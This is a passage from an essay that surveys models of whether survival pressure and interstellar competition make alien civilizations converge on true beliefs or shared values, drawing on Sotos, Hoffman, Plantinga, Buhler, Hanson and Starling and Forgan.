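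$$\frac{0.7}{P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_E}$$

If a civilization has a million actors, and all but one are so peaceful that each has a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of destroying it, those peaceful actors alone would give it a median lifetime of about 700,000 years. If the last actor has a one-in-a-hundred chance per year, the median falls to about 70 years. That actor accounts for 99.99 per cent of the danger, so even if all the others understood physics and ethics perfectly, the civilization's expected lifetime would be almost the same. Sotos notes that if anyone acquires the technology in order to end civilization, so that their probability is 1, the expected lifetime drops to zero.

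This is a serious problem for premise 3, which treats a species' beliefs as those of a single mind. In Sotos's model, the civilizations that survive are those in which nobody is both able and likely to destroy them, whether or not most people there are right. They could achieve this by restricting the technology, by building defences that work against every attack, or perhaps by watching everybody all the time. Sotos doubts that defences can keep up, and he does not know whether anything short of pervasive, perfect surveillance could bring the risk to zero.

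Such control would be a very strong advantage. If one civilization in a million eliminates the risk completely and the rest have a median lifetime of 700 years, the two kinds are about equally common after 14,000 years. After 28,000 years, the controlled ones outnumber the others by about a million to one. Nearly all the survivors would then share a trait that only one civilization in a million had at first, but that trait is the absence of a certain risk, which civilizations could achieve in different ways. One might have used secret police, another might never have developed biotechnology, and a third might be a hive in which only the queen makes decisions.

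Sotos's assumptions are pessimistic. In his model, the weapon never fails, and a civilization that falls silent counts as dead even if its people later rebuild it. Above all, nobody knows the value of $P$. If it were a thousand times smaller than in his example, the median lifetime would be 700,000 years, and the survivors would have needed much less control.

### Truth, restraint, control or good fortune

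In most of these models, a belief affects survival only if it changes something else, such as how fast a population grows or how many people can release a plague. Two civilizations with the same growth and security have the same chance of surviving, even if their beliefs differ. Survivors are therefore more likely to share restraint or control than true beliefs. Restraint matters more when the danger comes from something nearly everyone does, such as burning fuel, while control matters more when it comes from something hardly anyone would do.

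The qualities that help a civilization survive different dangers can also conflict. A government powerful enough to stop every lone attacker could also force a whole planet to keep burning coal. A civilization that faced both dangers would need some of each quality, and there may be many ways to combine them. Luck probably also explains a large share of the survivors, since the starting atmosphere matters so much in the work of Savitch and colleagues.

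Neither restraint nor control can fully replace knowledge, and the ozone layer is the best example. Manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as a safe replacement for the poisonous or flammable gases then used in refrigerators. A cautious society would have gladly adopted them, and a tightly controlled one might have made them compulsory. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that these gases could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Without such chemistry, nobody would have known what to restrain. But knowledge can also create dangers. A species that never invented refrigerators would not have faced this one, and the knowledge of genetics that cures diseases also increases the number of people who could cause a plague.

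A fair test of whether survival selects for truth would compare civilizations that were equally restrained, secure and lucky in their planets. Those with better practical knowledge would probably still survive somewhat more often, because they could notice unintended dangers. As in the earlier illustration, the ratio of their survival rate to that of the others would be above 1, though perhaps closer to 1.25 than to 10. The case that survival selects for moral truth is weaker, because in Sotos's formula a peace kept by fear is as safe as one kept by kindness if both give the same value of $P$.

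## Evolutionary models of true and false belief

Animals have offspring, unlike civilizations, and natural selection has worked on their nervous systems for more than 500 million years. If any kind of selection produces minds that track truth, this kind should. A mind tracks truth if the process by which it forms beliefs tends to yield true ones because they are true.

Philosophers disagree about whether evolution favors true beliefs. *Fusions of Consciousness* quotes Jerry Fodor, who saw nothing in evolutionary theory to suggest that cognition has any function except producing true beliefs. It also quotes Patricia Churchland, who thought that a brain's main job is to get the body's parts where they should be so that the animal survives. On her view, a better picture of the world is an advantage only if it suits the animal's way of life. If so, species that lived differently could evolve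 different pictures, and they would bring those pictures into the civilizations they built.

### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop. A file's icon may be blue and rectangular, although nothing in the computer's memory is. The icon is useful because it hides how the computer works. Mark et al. (2010), a group that includes Hoffman, argue that hiding the truth in this way can save an animal time and energy. Hoffman cites an Australian jewel beetle whose males try to mate with beer bottles, which are shiny and brown like a female's wing cases. Pursuing anything shiny and brown presumably worked well until people began discarding beer bottles.

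Hoffman does not think we should ignore what we see. In *Objects of consciousness*, he and the mathematician Chetan Prakash grant that the icon of a cobra gives us genuine information about what will happen if we grab its tail. But in a reply on Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), he denied that perceptions accurately represent even fitness, saying they only have to be good enough to beat the competition.

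Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, published in 2021 with Hoffman among the authors, turned this view into a theorem. Two animals compete for territories. One looks at the territories on offer, picks one and collects its payoff in fitness, and the other then picks from what is left. Both have the same senses. Both also know how common each state of the world is and what it pays. They differ only in how they decide:

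- For each percept, the Truth animal works out the single most likely state of the world. It then picks the percept whose most likely state pays best.
- For each percept, the Fitness-only animal averages the payoffs of all the states that might lie behind it, weighted by their probabilities. It then picks the percept with the highest average.

Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods, worth 20, 4 and 3. The richest makes up one seventh of the food and the others three sevenths each. The animals have two percepts, which we can think of as smells. The food worth 4 gives off smell A three quarters of the time and smell B otherwise, while for the other two foods it is the reverse. Behind smell A, the most likely food is the one worth 4. Behind smell B, it is the one worth 3. The Truth animal therefore always chooses A, which pays 5 on average. But B pays

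$$\tfrac{1}{5}\times 20 + \tfrac{1}{5}\times 4 + \tfrac{3}{5}\times 3 = 6.6$$

because one item in five with that smell is the rich food. The Fitness-only animal chooses B.

To find out which kind of animal takes over, let $a$ and $b$ be the average payoffs to Fitness-only when it plays against its own kind and against Truth, and let $c$ and $d$ be the payoffs to Truth in the same two cases. In a very large population, Truth dies out if $a \geq c$ and $b \geq d$ and at least one of these is a strict inequality. This is sure to happen, apart from exact ties, unless the two animals have the same favourite percept. Prakash and colleagues put the chance of that at $2/(|X|-1)$, where $|X|$ is the number of percepts. Over all possible payoffs and starting probabilities, the chance that Truth dies out is therefore at least

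$$\frac{|X|-3}{|X|-1}$$

The formula gives a minimum probability of one half for five percepts and 98 per cent for 101. For *Euglena*, a single-celled organism that *Further N-Frame networking dynamics of conscious observer-self agents* says has two percepts, the minimum is −1, which is uninformative because a probability cannot be negative.

The Fitness-only animal's success is less surprising than the theorem's name suggests, since by definition this animal picks the highest average payoff. To do so, it has to know how likely each state of the world is, or at least act as if it knew. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) separates cases like this, where fitness needs truth, from cases where a shortcut is enough. In the food example, the Fitness-only animal takes account of the one item in five that is rich, while the Truth animal treats every item with smell B as poor. Most people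 would probably say that the Truth animal has the worse grasp of the facts. The abstract of the published version is suitably conditional, since it starts by assuming that perception involves inferring the state of the objective world, which Hoffman's group itself considers a mistake.

The bound also depends on what "all possible payoffs" means. There are 24 ways to assign four different payoffs to four amounts of a resource, and only two of them rise or fall steadily. With ten amounts, only two in 3.6 million do. A companion paper, *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020), likewise showed that a randomly chosen payoff function will almost never preserve the order of a large set of states. But payoffs in nature are not chosen at random. An animal can die of thirst with too little water and drown with too much, as Prakash and Stephens's group says, but the payoff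 changes smoothly in between. When similar amounts have similar payoffs, the most likely state is usually a fair guide to the average payoff, so the two animals should choose the same territory more often than the bound allows for.

### An illustration with two percepts

The theorem compares ways of deciding, but Hoffman's more striking claim is about the percepts themselves. A hypothetical example shows how false percepts can outcompete true ones. A resource comes in amounts of 1, 2, 3 and 4, all equally common, with fitness values of 1, 4, 4 and 1 respectively. An animal that can see only two shades compares two random options and takes the one that looks better.

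If the shades sort the resource by amount, 1 and 2 look dark while 3 and 4 look light. Each shade pays 2.5 on average, so seeing them is no help and the animal earns 2.5. If the shades sort by payoff, 2 and 3 look light while 1 and 4 look dark. At least one of the options is light three quarters of the time, so the animal earns

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\times 4 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 1 = 3.25$$

Now suppose that the payoffs change to 1, 2, 3 and 4 but the shades stay as they were.

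| What looks alike | Payoffs 1, 4, 4, 1 | Payoffs 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar amounts (1 with 2, 3 with 4) | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Amounts that paid the same at first (1 with 4, 2 with 3) | 3.25 | 2.5 |

If the original payoffs hold a fraction $p$ of the time, the average payoff is $3 - 0.5p$ for the truthful shades and $2.5 + 0.75p$ for the others. The truthful shades do better when $p$ is below 0.4.

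The conflict exists only because the animal has too few shades. With four shades, it could tell every amount apart and would earn 3.25 under the original payoffs and about 3.1 under the new ones, the best possible result in both cases. Extra distinctions never reduce the best achievable payoff if making them uses no resources, as Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does Less Information Pay?*, a preprint that works through every way of grouping four states. But an animal can have a lot of information and still lack the part it needs. In one of the preprint's cases, one bit is enough to solve a task perfectly, while a different 1.5 bits give the right answer only 75 per cent of the time.

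Real brains need resources to perceive accurately. *The evolution of lossy compression* (2015) treats fitness as depending on both perceptual errors and the resources needed to avoid them. It predicts that animals will stall at the threshold between coarse and fine perception if their environment becomes more complex faster than evolution can make brains more efficient.

### Animals with more than one goal

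Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, point out that animals rarely have just one use for what they see. They imagine a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water and whose best food lives in fresh water. If the frog's senses told it only whether a pool was good for eggs, very fresh and very salty pools would look the same, and it would have trouble finding food. The frog could avoid this if hunger changed how pools looked to it, but Berke and colleagues doubt that perception works like that, since lines of equal length in a visual illusion still look unequal after we measure them.

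Berke and colleagues tested this reasoning in simulations. A thousand artificial animals see each of eleven amounts of a resource in one of two colours, initially assigned at random. Each animal makes 100 choices and leaves offspring in proportion to its total payoff. In every offspring, the colour of each amount has a one in a thousand chance of switching. They call an animal's colours veridical, or truthful, if every amount in one colour is smaller than every amount in the other.

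After 1,500 generations, truthful colours were the most common kind in only 8 per cent of runs with one payoff function, 12 per cent with five, and 97 per cent with 2,000. Fewer payoff functions were enough if they differed sufficiently. With just two that overlapped by about a tenth, truthful colours were the most common kind in every run, and when the overlap was about half, they were the most common in 91 per cent of runs.

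Prakash and Stephens's group had said that changing payoffs make no difference to their theorem, because both animals face the same payoffs at any given moment. This is correct, and it does not contradict the simulations. The theorem compares two decision rules while holding the senses fixed, whereas the simulations compare different senses under a single decision rule. Truthful colours evolve in the simulations even though all the animals use the Fitness-only rule, which is to choose the colour with the highest average payoff.

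Truth is a low standard here, since a creature that can only tell less from more meets it. The result also requires that similar amounts mostly have similar payoffs. Berke and colleagues allow that an animal with few goals, perhaps a dung beetle, might still see the world through the kind of interface Hoffman describes.

The philosopher Manolo Martínez, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, argues that truthful signals are also useful when an animal has to combine several clues. Some bark beetles choose a tree by both its smell and the colour of its bark. In his model, the strength of a smell runs from 0 to 1. The best strength is 0.2 if the bark is dark and 0.8 if it is light. The nose can send only four signals, and a separate part of the beetle detects the colour. If the signals keep the smells in order of strength, the beetle scores 0.66 on average. If they instead indicate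 directly how good the tree is, it scores at most 0.44, because the nose cannot detect the colour of the bark.

Martínez's comparison varies both the order of the signals and the beetle's flexibility. The beetle with ordered signals reverses its preferences when the bark changes, while the others always prefer the same signal. Some of the first beetle's advantage may therefore come from its flexibility, and an equally flexible beetle with less orderly signals might do nearly as well. His point still seems right that a sense organ serving many purposes should track what is there, and the rest of the animal should determine how that information is used. Angelucci et al., in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, reach a related conclusion about changing environments, where they expect seemingly useless information to increase fitness up to a point.

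Dalla Riva's recent preprint, *Between Interface and Truth*, proves a more general result that covers both sides of the dispute. If an animal must use the same percepts for all its tasks, and has enough percepts, the best ones separate two states of the world whenever some task that matters requires different estimates for them. States that no task distinguishes can look the same without making the animal worse at any task. With only one task, the best percepts form Hoffman's interface. As tasks are added, the animal has to distinguish more of the world, but never more than its tasks require.

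The same reasoning suggests that alien species might share the knowledge needed for tasks they both faced. Two species that both had to stop plagues, for example, would need to distinguish what spreads a disease from what does not, however different their other tasks were. This supports the weak conclusion that survivors share some practical knowledge, but gives no reason to expect them to share a complete theory, because no animal's survival has depended on whether light is a vibration in an ether.

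### Plantinga's argument and the Milvian bridge

A belief leads to action only in combination with a desire, so a false belief can produce the right behaviour if the desire is strange enough. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga used this in 1993 to argue against naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. He imagined an early human called Paul who meets a tiger and needs to run away. Paul may run because he thinks the tiger is dangerous and he wants to live. But he may instead like the idea of being eaten, think that this particular tiger is unlikely to oblige, and run off to look for a better one. Either way he survives. Plantinga's argument goes roughly like this:

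1. Natural selection favours useful behaviour, and many combinations of beliefs and desires lead to the same behaviour.
2. So if naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that our minds are reliable is either low or impossible to estimate.
3. Anyone who accepts both and understands this has a reason to distrust all of their beliefs.
4. Those beliefs include naturalism and evolution, so nobody can rationally accept both.

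Plantinga, a Christian, concluded that we should give up naturalism. He later illustrated step 2 with a calculation. If someone has 1,000 independent beliefs, each as likely to be false as true, the chance that at least three quarters of them are true is less than $10^{-58}$. The arithmetic is right, but beliefs are not independent, because a few abilities, such as sight and memory, produce thousands of beliefs that tend to be right or wrong together.

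Paul's odd beliefs also work only while his goals stay the same. If he wants to keep a child safe, the belief that tigers are unlikely to eat anyone could get the child killed. He would need another strange desire to correct for it, and then another for the next situation. Natural selection would have to get each pairing of belief and desire right separately, whereas one true belief about tigers serves every purpose. Truthful colours do best in Berke and colleagues' simulations for much the same reason.

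Plantinga has a better example, of a tribe who think that everything is a witch. They believe that this tiger-witch is dangerous and that berry-witch is good to eat. All these beliefs are false, because there are no witches, but the tribe will behave as sensibly as anyone else. Their beliefs keep every distinction that matters in practice and are wrong only about what the things are. Natural selection would not correct an error like that, so a civilization could survive any number of crises and still hold it.

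The philosophers of science Paul Griffiths and John Wilkins reply to this kind of scepticism one subject at a time. In *When do evolutionary explanations of belief debunk belief?* (2010), they say that the simplest reply is to show that the truth of some class of beliefs is connected to evolutionary success. They call this connection a Milvian bridge, after the battle near Rome that the emperor Constantine won in 312, supposedly after seeing a cross in the sky. His victory would support his new religion only if he won because the religion was true. Everyday beliefs pass this test, since people who run from tigers live longer because tigers really are dangerous. According to *Evolutionary debunking arguments, commonsense and scepticism*, Griffiths and Wilkins think it is a mistake to treat tracking fitness and tracking truth as rivals, because the mind may track fitness by tracking truth.

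Scientific beliefs have only an indirect link between evolutionary success and truth. Believing in electrons did not help our ancestors have more children, but scientists test such beliefs using refined forms of everyday abilities such as observing, counting and comparing. According to Philosophical Disquisitions (2011), Griffiths and Wilkins find no such link for moral or religious beliefs. Their position on morality is therefore close to Sharon Street's.

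Both sides rely on biology. Griffiths and Wilkins use it to defend the minds that discovered it, to which a thorough sceptic will object, but Hoffman and Plantinga also use it to raise their doubts about those minds. Hoffman's position is especially awkward because his theorem is about animals and territories, which he thinks are only icons. His group appeals to "universal Darwinism", the idea that natural selection is an abstract process that does not need physical organisms. But they still have to trust their evolved brains to reason about that process.

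A bigger limitation for the convergence argument is that natural selection prepares a species only for problems its ancestors faced. As the Psychonomic Society's *#interfacetheory* observes, the Earth does not look round, and we do not feel it travelling at nearly 70,000 miles per hour. These mistakes were harmless to our ancestors. But developmental crises come from new technology, so they involve the kind of facts on which evolved common sense is least reliable, such as a change in the carbon dioxide content of the air, which nobody can smell.

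### Misbeliefs that pay

In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett looked for false beliefs that natural selection had favoured in their own right, rather than mistakes it had failed to remove. Overcautious beliefs seem to provide many examples. A commenter on Leiter Reports (2019) mentions one from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, in which a prey animal sees a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away and benefits by fleeing sooner.

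Suppose that one rustle in a hundred comes from a predator, that fleeing reduces an animal's fitness by 1 unit, and that failing to flee from a predator reduces it by 1,000. Ignoring a rustle then reduces fitness by 10 units on average, so the animal should flee every time. If it fled because it believed a predator was there, its belief would be false 99 times in 100. But it could just as well flee because it correctly believed that there might be one. McKay and Dennett therefore exclude cases that could be explained by a cautious policy alone.

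After excluding these and other candidates, they were left with positive illusions, the tendency of healthy people to overrate their abilities, their control over events and their future. In 1994, for example, the psychologist Geoffrey Reed and his colleagues reported that men with AIDS who had realistically accepted their likely death died about nine months sooner than those who had not. The evidence is not conclusive, since some men may have been realistic because they could tell they were sicker than their tests suggested.

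False beliefs can also benefit a group. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) describes simulated agents that act selfishly on the payoffs they perceive, which may differ from the real ones. In less competitive environments, they evolve misperceptions that lead them to cooperate. An agent that suddenly saw the true payoffs could exploit its neighbours and do better than them, at least for a while. If a similar delusion prevented war on a planet with nuclear weapons, losing it could be fatal. This is a counterexample to premise 3, the claim that survival depends on being aligned with reality, if alignment requires beliefs to be true and not only safe.

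Overconfidence fits premise 3 much better. In Dominic Johnson and James Fowler's 2011 model, individuals who overrate their own strength claim resources that more realistic rivals leave alone. This helps them if the resource is valuable enough compared with the harm a fight would do. In a nuclear war the harm would outweigh almost any prize, so an illusion that once helped those who held it could destroy their descendants. Technology has made the illusion far more dangerous without making it any more false, as the convergence argument predicts. Even so, a species could avoid this disaster by correcting one mistake about its own strength, or by keeping overconfident people away from the weapons.

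### Science as collective error correction

People who reason badly alone can reason well in a group. In one version of a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to say which cards you must turn over to check whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, but most people choose A and 4. When David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a version of the puzzle in 1998, 9 per cent of those who worked alone solved it, as did about three quarters of the groups that discussed it. People seem to be better at finding mistakes in others' arguments than in their own.

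Scientists regularly check one another's observations. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced that he had discovered N-rays, which he said slightly brightened a faint spark, and dozens of other scientists soon reported seeing the effect. Blondlot was sincere, but private reflection had not revealed his error. The following year the American physicist Robert Wood visited his laboratory and, in the dark, secretly removed the prism that was supposed to bend the rays. The observers kept reporting the same results, and most physicists soon stopped believing in N-rays.

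Collective checking works best when people make different mistakes. If ten reviewers work independently and each has a 50 per cent chance of missing an error, all ten will miss it about once in a thousand times. But if one error in ten is of a kind that no member of the species can notice, the reviewers will miss at least one error in ten, however many of them there are. Instruments can reveal some of these errors by detecting things that our senses cannot. In 1801 Johann Ritter discovered ultraviolet light, which humans cannot see, by observing that it darkened silver chloride. Instruments help less when the shared error is in the questions people think of asking.

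Scientists also face incentives that do not always reward true findings. In 2016 Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath modelled laboratories that compete for influence by publishing. In their model, successful laboratories produce more new ones, which copy their methods. Careless methods yield more false discoveries and therefore more papers, so selection favours them even if nobody intends to cheat. Attempts to repeat published experiments slowed the decline in rigour but did not stop it.

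Something similar may have happened in psychology. In 2015 a large group of researchers reported repeating 100 published studies. Statistically significant results appeared in 97 per cent of the original studies and 36 per cent of the repetitions. However, psychologists themselves organised the test and published the embarrassing result.

Science can correct errors that natural selection left in individual minds, most reliably when someone will notice a failure, such as a collapsed bridge or an ineffective vaccine. An old civilization could have excellent medicine and also a cosmology that had lasted a million years because it was fashionable. Selection by survival might favour a habit of checking beliefs more than any particular belief, because a fixed stock of true beliefs protects a civilization only from dangers it already understands, and checking gives it some chance against new ones.

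## Models of competition between surviving civilizations

Unlike the dice in Arthur and Nicholson's game, which could only disappear, civilizations that survive their crises can reproduce by sending out colonies. Each colony can pass its founders' values on, with changes, to colonies of its own, so Darwinian selection can start again among the survivors and spread values that none of them held when the crises ended. Even if every survivor began with the same moral code, their descendants might not keep it.

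### Denmark and France

In the essay sequence *What values will control the Future?*, Buhler (2023) tried to predict what powerful civilizations would value. He relies mainly on his argument in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* that some values encourage expansion more than others, so we should expect to find those values more often among the civilizations that control the most resources.

*What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference*, which also lists the seven conditions for acting on a moral truth, illustrates the idea with two countries. Denmark wants to follow the moral truth, which requires producing one thing and avoiding another. France wants to occupy as much of space as possible. The Danes must divide their effort between spreading and making sure they spread the right thing. They might even conclude that they should stay at home, because a war with France would do too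 much harm. The French can put everything into ships and weapons, so they end up with most of the territory, whichever country is right about ethics.

Buhler considers the thesis trivially true and is unsure how much it matters. He expects selection among groups within a civilization to be much stronger than selection between civilizations, unless somebody locks in the civilization's values early on.

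A rough calculation supports him. The volume that a civilization can reach grows as the cube of the time since it set out. Suppose two distant civilizations expand at the same speed for about a billion years, but one first spends a million years thinking about ethics. It ends up with $0.999^3$ of the other's volume, or 0.3 per cent less. But if two civilizations share a planet and one leaves even a thousand years after the other, its ships may find every star they reach already occupied. For distant civilizations, travelling slowly loses more volume than starting late. One that travelled 10 per cent slower throughout, perhaps to avoid damaging worlds on the way, would get 27 per cent less. One of Buhler's readers pointed out that even this difference would vanish if engines were good enough for everybody to travel at nearly the speed of light.

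The Danes could also colonize space first and think later. Buhler calls this the convergent preemptive colonization argument and cites Carl Shulman, who argued in 2012 that a civilization that wanted to fill space with happy people would expand nearly as eagerly as one that wanted only to expand. Another reader compared full technological development to the summit of a mountain. Nobody knows how many paths lead up. If there are many, a civilization that finds one immoral can take another, but if the only path includes a step that some civilizations refuse to take, others will overtake them.

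### The frontier and the interior

Buhler's thesis draws on a 1998 paper by Robin Hanson, who expected colonists at the leading edge of an expanding wave to value whatever kept them there. A critic replied to Buhler that this pressure acts only at the edge. Most of a large civilization lives behind it, where no empty stars are left to colonize. In a civilization that fills a sphere with a radius of 100 million light years, an edge 1,000 light years deep would make up about 0.003 per cent of the volume.

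The people of the interior are still descended from racers, so they might have inherited the racers' values. How common those values become depends on how much values vary and how faithfully colonies copy them. Suppose that racers, who care only about reaching new stars first, run one frontier colony in a thousand, and that in each round of settlement they found 10 per cent more new colonies per existing colony than everyone else. They are in the majority after 73 rounds. But if one in ten of their new colonies loses interest in racing, racers slowly become rarer, because $1.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$.

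The critic argued that the universe would not fill with people who want only to expand, whether values stayed fixed or changed a great deal. If values never change, the civilization ends up only as expansionist as the keenest of its first colonists, who may not be very keen. If values change a great deal, those who race ruthlessly to expand may well take over the frontier, but people in the interior then have time to develop other values, and selection there favours long survival and the efficient use of materials.

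He also objected that a civilization cannot spend the same surplus on both expanding and fighting within itself, so selection cannot be intense at every level at once. He wrote that "cancer cells don't build spaceships." Buhler answered that he was claiming only that those keenest to colonize will colonize more. That claim is hard to deny, but it is much weaker than Buhler's suggestion that the values best suited to expansion will eventually win.

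### Grabby aliens

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) modelled expanding civilizations in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They call a civilization grabby if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the region it controls and lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it.

Hanson and colleagues start from the observation that humans seem to have arrived early. If dead matter has to pass through $n$ very unlikely steps to become an advanced civilization, the chance that it does so within time $T$ grows as $T^n$. With their middle estimate of six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Most stars will outlive the sun, some by a factor of about two thousand, so we would expect nearly all advanced life to appear long after us. They explain our early date by a deadline, since grabby civilizations will fill the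 universe before long and a species like ours can arise only where they have not yet arrived.

Hanson and colleagues infer how fast civilizations expand from the fact that we see no regions of the sky under their control. If a civilization sets out from a billion light years away at half the speed of light, its light reaches us after a billion years and its ships after two billion, so anyone here could see it coming for a billion years. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, they could see it coming for only about ten million. The expansion of space changes these figures, but faster civilizations are still visible for less time before they arrive. Hanson and colleagues therefore conclude that expanding civilizations spread at more than half the speed of light. They estimate that such civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, that each will eventually hold between 100,000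 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

Nobody has observed a grabby civilization, and these numbers depend on the assumption that we would notice one. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts part of the model but rejects that assumption, because machines might spread without changing how a galaxy looks. Hanson and colleagues concede that if the changes were subtle, we could not estimate how fast civilizations expand from the fact that we see none.

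These models do not assume that most civilizations want to expand. On Earth, species, cultures and organizations have tended to move into empty territory when they could, and those that did left more descendants, whatever their motives. Even if only one civilization in a thousand expands into space this way, those few may end up with nearly all the territory.

### Counting civilizations or counting stars

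Suppose there are 1,000 quiet civilizations for every grabby one, and each quiet civilization holds 1,000 stars, making a million in total. Hanson and colleagues count about 100 million stars in an average galaxy, so at the low end of their estimate of its size, the grabby civilization holds ten trillion. If all the quiet civilizations condemned conquest and the grabby one did not, 99.9 per cent of civilizations would agree that conquest is wrong, but they would hold only one ten-millionth of the occupied stars.

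Each surviving civilization counts once in the convergence argument, however many stars it occupies, so on these figures the argument's conclusion would be very nearly right. But the civilization at a randomly chosen inhabited star would almost certainly have values that 99.9 per cent of civilizations reject. Buhler's thesis is about stars rather than civilizations, so it is compatible with the convergence argument, though the two can seem to conflict.

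Bostrom observes in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) that people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. A civilization with such easily satisfied wants has little reason to seek a second galaxy. Civilizations with such values could therefore be the most common survivors in the universe and still occupy very little of it.

The size of a civilization's territory also depends partly on luck in when it arose. In Hanson and colleagues' simulations, the earliest expanders tend to end up with the most galaxies because they have the longest time to spread before they meet a neighbour. A species that started half a billion years before the others would keep that advantage even if nearly all its beliefs outside engineering were false.

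### Splinter groups

A civilization that prefers not to expand also has to stop all its members from expanding. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated that a civilization able to collect all the sun's energy could launch probes towards every reachable galaxy using about six hours of that output. Because the launch would take so little energy, a small faction might be able to do it alone, even if nearly everybody else opposed expansion. The majority might also expand reluctantly, to deny resources to rivals or to its own dissidents.

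The arithmetic is the same as in John Sotos's model of lone attackers. If a civilization contains 1,000 groups that could launch a mission, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing so, the median wait for the first launch is about 700 years. On a scale of millions of years, a peaceful majority hardly delays the first launch.

However, a government that survived Sotos's lone attackers by watching everyone all the time could presumably also stop a starship from leaving. If most survivors got through their crises by this kind of control, splinter groups would be rarer than Armstrong and Sandberg suppose, and the universe would be settled by civilizations that survived with less control, or by a few strict governments that chose to expand.

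Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, doubts that there would be much colonization. He says we can know nothing about what aliens ultimately want, but that any intelligent agent has to preserve itself and acquire resources to achieve its goals. Since carrying goods between stars costs more than making them at home, he thinks the only resource worth fetching would be information. He therefore expects old civilizations to hide, gather information about others and destroy those that look dangerous. If even one civilization in the Galaxy behaved this way, the rest would be in danger whether or not they shared its fears.

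If Lane is right, old civilizations would converge on caution and secrecy, but their ultimate goals would not converge. His case against colonization is incomplete, because colonists can use a star's resources where they find them and don't have to ship anything home. Civilizations may also be less likely to adopt the same means than he assumes. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) modelled agents with randomly chosen preferences and found only weak tendencies for them to pursue the same means.

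### Parasites and mutualists

If crises reward restraint and races reward haste, the survivors of the first may lose the second. Starling and Forgan (2018), in *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation*, simulated both stages. They treat a civilization as an organism living on its planet, with a virulence $\tilde\alpha$ that runs from −1 for a mutualist, which benefits its planet, to +1 for a parasite, which uses it up. The chance that a young civilization destroys itself is

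$$P = \frac{1}{\tilde\nu(1-\tilde\alpha)}$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than that, where $\tilde\nu$ measures how well the planet recovers. On a planet where $\tilde\nu$ is 4, an extreme mutualist has a 12.5 per cent chance of destroying itself, a civilization with a virulence of zero has a 25 per cent chance, and a moderate parasite with a virulence of 0.5 has a 50 per cent chance.

Starling and Forgan gave civilizations random values of $\tilde\alpha$ and placed them in a simulated Milky Way. When civilizations could settle only the planets of their own star, about five times as many extreme mutualists as extreme parasites survived. When they could also travel between stars at up to one hundred-thousandth of the speed of light, the peak number of parasites roughly doubled. At one ten-thousandth, or 30 kilometres per second (Voyager 1 travels at about 17), parasites were the most numerous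 kind. At one thousandth, they dominated, and the peak number of mutualists fell to a third.

Both results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Parasites die young because the formula gives them a higher risk of dying. They win the race because the model lets only parasites send out interstellar colonists and makes the most virulent travel fastest. Mutualists might have done just as well if the model had let them send colonists in fast ships. The simulation also leaves out empty worlds and colonies that start further colonies, and no civilization changes its strategy.

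Starling and Forgan conclude that mutualists probably prevail in the real Galaxy, because large ships would need too much energy to travel fast. They put the energy needed to bring one tonne to a tenth of the speed of light at $4.5 \times 10^{17}$ joules and describe this as ten times the world's energy consumption, but the world uses that much in less than a day. A ship that could keep people alive for generations would weigh far more than a tonne, so they may still be right about our own century, but a civilization with a million years ahead of it could probably supply the energy. Hanson and colleagues think some civilizations expand at half the speed of light, which is 5,000 times the speed at which parasites took the lead.

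Even so, the model describes a possibility that the convergence argument overlooks. If crises do eliminate every species that ruins its planet, the survivors would all agree on restraint while they had nowhere else to go. Once they could leave, a colony that abandoned restraint would no longer die with the planet it ruined. Starling and Forgan wonder whether a mutualist civilization would keep its habits then, and they have no answer.

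### Races that might make founders alike

Selection could also make expanding civilizations more alike. In *The convergent path to the stars*, Maxime Riché argues that the people who shape a spacefaring civilization have already won a long series of contests. Some of these contests leave only the leading competitor, while others eliminate only a fraction of the competitors. Riché weights civilizations by the resources their descendants will take, so his argument applies to civilizations that expand rather than to the typical survivor.

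The first competition is between kinds of chemistry. The speed at which different kinds of life produce civilizations may vary by many powers of ten, so the fastest kind should appear first and most often, and take up most of the space. Riché expects it to use carbon and water, as we do. Planets compete next, and they must be large enough to keep their air but small enough for light to get through it. Then one species comes to dominate its planet. Riché expects this species to be social, large-brained, land-dwelling and able to grip things. After that, regions compete, then countries, then companies, and finally individuals. He thinks between ten and ten thousand people on Earth might end up with most of the influence.

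He adds that similar problems tend to produce similar solutions. Any society that builds large things together has to deal with free riders, and any society that delegates has to find out whether its agents are honest. He thinks war, pollution, a loss of interest in science and other dangers might remove some civilizations on the way, but that they have much less effect than the races.

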